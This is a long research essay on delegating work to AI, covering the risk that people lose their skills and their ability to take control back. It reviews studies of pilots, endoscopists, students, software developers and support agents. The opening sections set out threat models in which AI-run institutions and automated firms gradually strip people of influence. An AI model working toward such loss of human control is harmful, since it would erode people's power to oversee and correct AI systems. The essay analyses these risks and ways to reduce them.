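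### When institutions no longer need people

The firms in the payoff table want human control back. Other institutions may not, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the power to insist on it. Institutions have served human interests partly because voters and consumers demanded it, but also because the institutions needed people. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they had reasons to provide schooling and extend political rights. Companies needed workers, who spent their wages on what other companies produced. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

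Competition could remove the need for human workers. Companies can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may become slower and more expensive than its rivals, and states face similar pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues add that the human alternative may decline before the AI is ready, because people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace.

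Delegation to AI would be harder to reverse because it would also weaken people's means of demanding a reversal. Strikes have little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to fear from its citizens. Redistribution would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. One country could limit its own use of AI, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and think success would require international coordination.

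Their closest historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive after a state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. Norway is a limited test, because the state still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

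Others made related arguments earlier, some of which Kulveit and colleagues discuss. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that machine learning would make people much better at achieving what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. The figures that might prompt a reversal could then look good throughout. Andrew Critch described a "production web" in 2021, and again with Stuart Russell in 2023. In this story, companies automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other fully automated companies. They eventually form a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect people. A company that returned decisions to humans would be a slow partner for all the others, so the penalty for going back would rise with the number of companies that had automated, which is another case of increasing returns.

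### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like gradual disempowerment include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses, and leave out the conflict and resistance that could slow or reverse the process. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Writers Guild of America, which contested the use of AI in its 2023 strike. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better than earlier generations did, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to take different paths, and thinks the European Union, for example, is better placed to absorb job losses.

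Jedlička argues that expectations alone could change the course of AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they believe transformative AI is coming. Such an upheaval could redirect or stop AI development before transformative AI arrives. Forecasting disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how organised resistance would develop, but they give reasons why it might fail. AI surveillance could help a government stop protests early, and automated security forces would not refuse orders the way soldiers and police officers sometimes do. Jedlička's own historical evidence is also mixed. He accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise to defend it.

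The disagreement is partly about timing. The 2023 writers' strike had leverage because film studios still needed writers. If such leverage shrinks as delegation advances, resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. By then, political victory might not be enough, because a government elected on a promise to remove AI from hospitals would still need people who could read X-rays. More encouragingly, he also expects countries to move at different speeds, so those that delegated late would still have experienced people who could teach the others.

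### How large the penalty is

A firm in the payoff table gains 2 from restoring human control but loses customers worth 4 if it does so alone. If it lost customers worth only 1, it would restore control without waiting for its rival, and nobody would need an agreement or a rule. The size of this loss for real firms cannot be derived from theory. Singh and colleagues use no data from real firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who resist AI, but do not estimate how large a disadvantage that would require or how long it would take.

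The penalty must vary widely between activities. A trading firm whose rivals react in milliseconds could lose most of its business if a person had to approve every trade. The NHS has no comparable rival in breast screening, so it could return to two human readers without losing patients to a competitor, though it would have to find the money and the radiologists. Some firms may even gain by reverting, because customers who distrust AI will prefer a company that employs people, and some companies have already brought staff back after replacing them with AI. A public failure of a widely used system would probably make such customers more common, but an operator that reverted because it alone suspected a fault would not have that benefit and would face the full penalty.

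Researchers could estimate the penalty for reverting alone by comparing prices, costs and customer numbers before and after at firms that reverted while their competitors kept delegating. The estimate would probably be too low, because firms that expect a large penalty seldom try to revert.

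## Experiments that take the automation away

Employers who automate a task usually still expect someone to take over when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes people less able to take over. Bainbridge based this argument on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits and ran no experiment, but later researchers have tested parts of it.

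### Bainbridge's argument

Skilled operators of an industrial process can move its output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the process like a beginner. Such an operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

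Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also need practice to acquire it, since classroom teaching means little to someone who has never seen the process respond. In 1983 former manual operators were supervising the automated plants, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack their skills. Even an expert needs time to catch up with a plant's current state. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

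Watching the automation is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than the operators do, it can hardly rely on those operators to check the computer.

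Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. One remedy was for operators to control the system by hand for a short time in every shift, or to practice on a simulator where that wasn't feasible. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so operators would also need training in general problem-solving strategies.

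### Airline pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots are good subjects for testing this argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

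The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact. While arriving at an airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 8% of the time. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments, this rose to 15%, and errors of more than 300 feet in altitude rose from 2% to 10%. With only 16 pilots, these differences could be due to chance. Only two of them said they sometimes practised flying by hand from the basic instruments.

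They had much more trouble with navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune the equipment, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Four failed to set the right course for the final approach, and seven misplaced the point at which a crew must abandon the landing if it can't see the runway. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping an up-to-date picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work."

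Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters all drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times. Nearly all the pilots eventually diagnosed the airspeed fault.

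These results support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than those about manual control. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the difficulty came from years of automation, and false airspeed readings would trouble most crews anyway. An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, gives stronger evidence that disuse was to blame. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

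Pilots might be able to preserve these thinking skills by following closely what the computer does. Casner and colleagues asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). If people could sustain their attention, this would be a simple way to keep them able to take over from the computer. But the less attentive pilots may have been worse navigators to begin with, and if Bainbridge is right about vigilance, telling people to pay attention probably won't achieve much.

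### How fast unused skills fade

Thinking skills also fade faster than physical ones in studies of people who stop using a skill altogether. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from such studies. The average loss was 0.75 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary) for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.15 leaves the average person performing worse than about 87% of people who have just finished training. Accuracy fell much more than speed (1.00 against 0.32), which is worrying because checking work depends more on accuracy than on speed.

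The analysis is less clear about how the loss changes over time. The average loss was 1.01 after a day to a week without use, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 after more than a year, though the last figure is based on only three results. People presumably don't recover skills by leaving them unused for longer, so the smaller loss at one to three months probably reflects differences between the tasks in the studies.

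*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 results for skills that involve movement. After about 6.5 months without practice, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training. It took about 13 months for them to lose half of their gain in speed. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which is limited to training relevant to organisations, puts the average loss at only 0.38 standard deviations and finds no clear linear relationship with time.

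The figure of 6.5 months does not apply directly to experienced staff. About 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratories, where people typically learn a task, stop and return for a test. A radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years has had far more practice than these participants, and earlier reviews rated continued practice after first getting a task right as one of the best protections against forgetting. Delegation also seldom removes all practice at once. Still, a hospital that relied on recently trained staff as its fallback, but gave them no mammograms to read, would probably see their skills decline noticeably within a year.

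### Learners who never acquire the skill

The pilots had once been able to navigate without a computer. Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never learn to do it without AI, in which case a refresher course would have no skill to restore.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, as they report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only their textbooks and notes, a second could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and guidance but not the answer. All of them then sat an exam without AI.

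Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice but about the same as the textbook group in the exam, so their practice gains did not turn into extra learning. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both tools successful.

Working adults can miss out on learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once, and had them learn it. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could produce the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged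 50% and the others 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest in debugging, the skill people would most need to find mistakes in an AI's code.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some AI users spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped people learn. They also think tools that do more of the work would probably reduce learning further. Coding agents now take on whole tasks with little prompting, so the experiment may understate AI's current effect on learning.

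Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but by Shen and Tamkin's own count, more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, which makes the result more relevant to experienced staff. People in any profession whose tools and methods change have to keep learning, so a team could lose its ability to work unaided without forgetting anything, because the work had changed.

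Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them, including one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned.

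The way people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in recordings of their participants. Four people who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI.

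However, people chose these approaches themselves, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, Shen and Tamkin's random assignment establishes the average effect of AI, but their comparison of ways to use it is only descriptive. The Turkish trial is more persuasive on this point because the researchers decided which version of GPT-4 each student got. The guided version largely removed the harm, so a tool's design can make a difference even among people who might otherwise ask for the answer.

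Employers could apply this to training juniors. The shadow assessments proposed at S:t Göran would probably do more good if junior radiologists had to commit to their own reading of an image before seeing the AI's. If they saw the AI's answer first, they might get through many cases and learn little from them.

### People who stop trying

Someone may also have a skill but be unwilling to use it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials in which American adults answered questions online, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the answers, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more questions to do alone, any of which they could skip without penalty.

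| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak performers remained in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

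The evidence that AI reduces willingness to try is therefore mixed, and it comes mostly from the reading trial, where people who had used AI skipped 8% of questions and the others skipped almost none. But reduced willingness plausibly explains at least part of the drop in performance, since people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Lack of practice may also have contributed, because many people in the AI group had let the assistant do the work just before the test.

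Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Each use of AI would then make the next more tempting, even while people's skill was still intact. This loop would add to the one in the mathematical models, where people delegate more because their skill has declined.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had access to it. Neither of these last two groups had any AI help, so the difference must come largely from the kind of people who chose to ignore the assistant. Those who asked for hints could also have done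 better largely because of the kind of people they were, rather than because asking for hints protects people, although the groups had performed similarly on the short test at the start.

Liu and colleagues paid everyone a fixed fee regardless of accuracy. A pilot or radiologist has much stronger reasons to persist, so skipping may be rarer at work. Shen and Tamkin, however, had trouble getting people to work without AI at all. In an early pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. These were online workers who wanted to finish a paid task, but an employer that introduced compulsory unaided practice might also have to check that staff were not using AI.

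### Minutes of AI use and years of delegation

None of the experiments with modern AI lasted long enough to show what years of delegation do. The trials by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes each, Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, and the Turkish students had six hours of practice in total. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. It could fade as people get used to working alone again, or build up with daily use of AI.

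*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, compared people who wrote essays with and without an AI assistant, and argued that its users accumulate "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues include it among the studies limited to small samples. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke compares its design to Shen and Tamkin's and objects to people treating such papers as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. Someone who has an AI write an essay will think less and remember less of the text. They missed some practice, but showing that they became worse writers would require testing their unaided writing before and after.

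The AI trials also mostly tested people who were learning something or doing short paid exercises, so they provide little evidence about experts who delegate work they have already mastered. Casner and colleagues tested experts after many years of automation, but could not compare their skills with what they had been before. The randomised study that Gan and Gan propose would avoid both problems if it followed experienced professionals for a year or more, and it could then measure their recovery. But few employers would want to withhold a useful tool from some of their staff for that long.

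People with the same poor score on an unaided test can need very different things to recover. If a hospital withdrew its AI reader, a radiologist who was out of practice might need some supervised refresher work. One who had trained with AI throughout might need much of the original training, from a teacher who could still read images alone. One who could do the work but disliked doing it without help might need only a good reason to try. The AI trials tested people soon after the help stopped, so they can't show how many would be in each position a month later.

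## Field studies of professionals who work with automation

Hospitals, airlines and call centres can show, over months or years, how experienced people do their ordinary work when automation is sometimes unavailable.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

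In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use an AI tool perform without it. Four Polish centres installed the tool in late 2021 for a trial in which the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after installation, leaving out the first 100 examinations after installation at each centre, while the doctors got used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

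Before the AI was installed, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause.

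The patients also differed between the two periods. More were men in the second, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. However, they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and they did not know why 37% of patients had come for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation for the fall.

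Workload is another possible cause. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the centres had more room for patients from the waiting list because Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme. Their count covers only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count did. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

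The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the installation, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could explain a lower rate on both kinds of day, but so could a loss of vigilance that the AI only partly made up for.

Much of the fall in detection also came from the five women among the 19 doctors, who did about a quarter of the later examinations without AI. If male and female doctors had each kept their earlier detection rates, they would have found an adenoma in about 40 more patients, about two thirds of them examined by women. With so few doctors, the difference between men and women could reflect something particular to one or two centres.

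Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably didn't forget their skills. They still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they stayed in practice. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. The trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people did worse within minutes of losing an assistant, are therefore a closer laboratory parallel than studies of skills that people have stopped using.

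A hospital deciding whether to keep its AI could easily miss this change. If it compared examinations with and without AI after installation, it would credit the tool with an improvement of 2.9 percentage points (25.3% against 22.4%). But both figures are below the 28.4% that the same doctors achieved before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

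In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work without AI. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials, but did not return to the question of workload.

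### What happened after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a reversal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through periods without AI, with it and after its removal. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, and the researchers recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

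| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for larger polyps, so only the changes are comparable. Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed.

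The trial is only weak evidence that doctors can stop using AI without losing skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some doctors found its alerts distracting, so the experienced group may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their result is also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but they were still learning. Their examinations in the last period took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed.

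A longer study found no decline either. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to a 2026 commentary on the study. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better even without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

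Based on these three studies, experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to lose skill rapidly and permanently, though a smaller or temporary loss is still possible. Doctors in all three studies continued to do many examinations without AI, so the results may not apply to a hospital that used AI for every examination for ten years.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Long-haul airline pilots make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, so they get much less recent practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, used this difference to study 57 pilots at a large European airline. In a simulator, the autopilot failed during the approach to Munich, and the pilots had to land by hand using the basic instruments. The airline scheduled nearly all of them for the test instead of asking for volunteers, who might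 have been unusually confident.

The 27 long-haul captains had flown about 15,000 hours on average but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains (26%) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow, compared with two first officers (7%).

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their recent simulator training had dealt more with decisions than with hand flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots still flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

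Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), whose work Gan and Gan cite, found a similar pattern among Boeing 737 pilots. On an approach flown by hand with one engine shut down, pilots who had done more hand flying in recent weeks controlled their speed better. Their career total of hand flying mattered less. But better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, which would produce the same pattern even if practice had no effect. That explanation works less well for Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul crews, who had few landings to practise on, whatever they preferred.

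Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had no better-practised pilots for comparison and could easily have missed a moderate decline. Their results are also compatible with those for the long-haul captains, because most of those captains stayed within the licensing limits even though they flew less precisely than the first officers.

Long-haul pilots get so little practice partly because of automation and partly because they make few landings. The first officers who did better also flew highly automated aircraft. The pilot studies are therefore better evidence about lack of practice than about automation itself. They suggest that an airline can't rely on decades of experience to keep its crews ready to take over, which is the reasoning behind rules on pilots' recent practice.

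### Customer-support agents during outages

Some workers keep what they learn from AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced a generative AI assistant. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and that new and less skilled agents gained most.

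The assistant occasionally broke down without warning, which let the economists see how agents performed without it. Agents who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The gains during outages were larger for agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If the agents had merely been copying its answers, their advantage should have disappeared when it stopped working.

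By contrast, Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot then did worse in the exam. The agents' assistant was trained on conversations by the company's best agents, so it showed novices how a skilled colleague would reply. Tsipursky suggests that the agents also learned by adapting its replies and seeing how customers reacted, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Repetition may have helped too, since an agent can reuse a good answer to a common question, while the students needed a method for new problems. None of the researchers tested these explanations against each other.

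The outages are weaker evidence about experts who delegate. The most skilled agents worked no faster with the assistant, and their work got slightly worse while they used it. Agents also followed only about 38% of its suggestions and remained responsible for every reply, so they had not handed over the job. The outages were too short to show how long the benefit would have lasted after a permanent withdrawal, and they don't show what would happen to agents who supervised a system that answered customers by itself. In accounting, staff who had relied on software for more than a decade had forgotten routine tasks by the time they lost the software.

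### What surveys of worried staff can show

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of the nurses and 77% of the physicians who responded said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't show how many of them have lost skills, or whether those who worry most have lost the most. People may worry because they have noticed a change in their own work, have read about the Polish endoscopists, or expect to use AI much more in future.

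Pilots are not reliable judges of their own skills. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots thought they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for an American airline licence. In Ebbatson's research, by contrast, 77% of pilots thought flying automated aircraft had weakened their hand flying, while examiners rated only 22% as noticeably weak. The pilots' skills could have declined and still been good, but an airline could not have used their answers to decide who needed training.

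Surveys are more useful for finding out whether staff would accept remedies. Doctors who fear losing a skill may be more willing to spend time practising it without AI, and their managers could ask them whether they would. A survey could also identify the tasks that staff feel least prepared to do without AI, so that a hospital knows where to start testing. Surveying the same people every year, and testing a sample of them without AI, would show whether their worries match any real decline in their skills.

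### Junior jobs and the training pipeline

In Lenharo's article, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that beginners used to do, and warns that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of their work. Employers also have less reason to hire beginners if an AI can do those tasks. A profession could then have too few experts to replace those who retire, even if everyone now in it remains highly skilled.

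Two studies from 2025 found some signs that AI is reducing employment among junior workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) used American CVs and job advertisements and found that junior employment had fallen at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that had not, mainly because of slower hiring rather than dismissals.

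Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt beginners in software even without AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found a decline when they left out technology companies, so that explanation is incomplete. But they measured how exposed an occupation was to AI, not whether each employer used it. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That is compatible with a decline among young workers in a few occupations, because they make up a small share of all employees.

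If high interest rates were the main cause of the decline in hiring, hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper, whereas a decline caused by AI would probably continue as the systems improve. Either way, a profession that later wants to take work back from AI will lack the people it failed to train.

It is harder to replace a generation of professionals who were never trained than to restore the skills of experts who are out of practice, since those experts can start refresher training at once. Suppose a profession hires 100 people a year and each stays for 30 years, so it has 3,000 members. If it stops hiring for five years, it will be 500 people short. To make up the shortage over the next five years, it would have to train 200 people a year, twice the usual number, with fewer experienced colleagues to teach them. The new recruits would also be years behind the people they were replacing.

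Because training takes time, a profession has to act before it runs short. Gan and Gan give the example of an organisation that loses 10% of its checking ability each period, where new training takes four periods to work. The organisation has to start with 37% more ability than the minimum it needs, or it will fall below that minimum before the training takes effect. In professions where training takes many years, the margin could be much larger, and managers trying to cut costs might see it as overstaffing.

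AI may also make beginners easier to train. Customer-support agents who had the assistant from the start took about two months to reach a level of output that took others eight to ten months. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. Six doctors are too few to settle this, and the support agents' progress was measured while they were using the assistant. But if AI does shorten training, a profession could rebuild faster than the simple arithmetic suggests, provided that employers still hire beginners and enough experts remain to teach them.

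## Histories of abandoned capabilities and the cost of rebuilding them

Some industries have tried to rebuild a skill after most of the people who had it were gone. In the best-known cases, none of which involve AI, a government or company stopped making something and needed it again years later.

### Why documents do not replace practitioners

An organisation that gives up an activity usually keeps some manuals and drawings, but these may not be enough to start again, though its managers may assume they are. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." He called the knowledge people cannot tell tacit knowledge. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Most cyclists stay upright without ever having heard of the rule from physics that relates the curve they must steer to their angle of lean and speed, and a beginner who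 memorised the rule would still fall off.

Much practical know-how could be written down, but nobody has bothered to. An employer can capture some of this by interviewing or filming staff before they leave. Other know-how cannot be put into words, so a novice has to learn it by working beside someone who can do the job, or by trial and error.

Polanyi thought that an art unused for a generation is lost, usually for good. That is probably too pessimistic. Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), mentions archaeologists who believe they have relearned how to make Stone Age flint tools. They cannot be sure that their technique is the original one, which matters to archaeologists but not to someone who only needs the skill back. A hospital rebuilding its ability to read mammograms could accept new readers who worked differently from the old ones, provided they found as many cancers.

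### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In a 1995 article that the book reprints, MacKenzie, a sociologist, and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, though many people say they never can be, because making them takes tacit knowledge as well as the knowledge in textbooks. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the practical skills would die out. A later government could still build them, but it would have to reinvent much of the work.

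The evidence comes largely from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The project's leader first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

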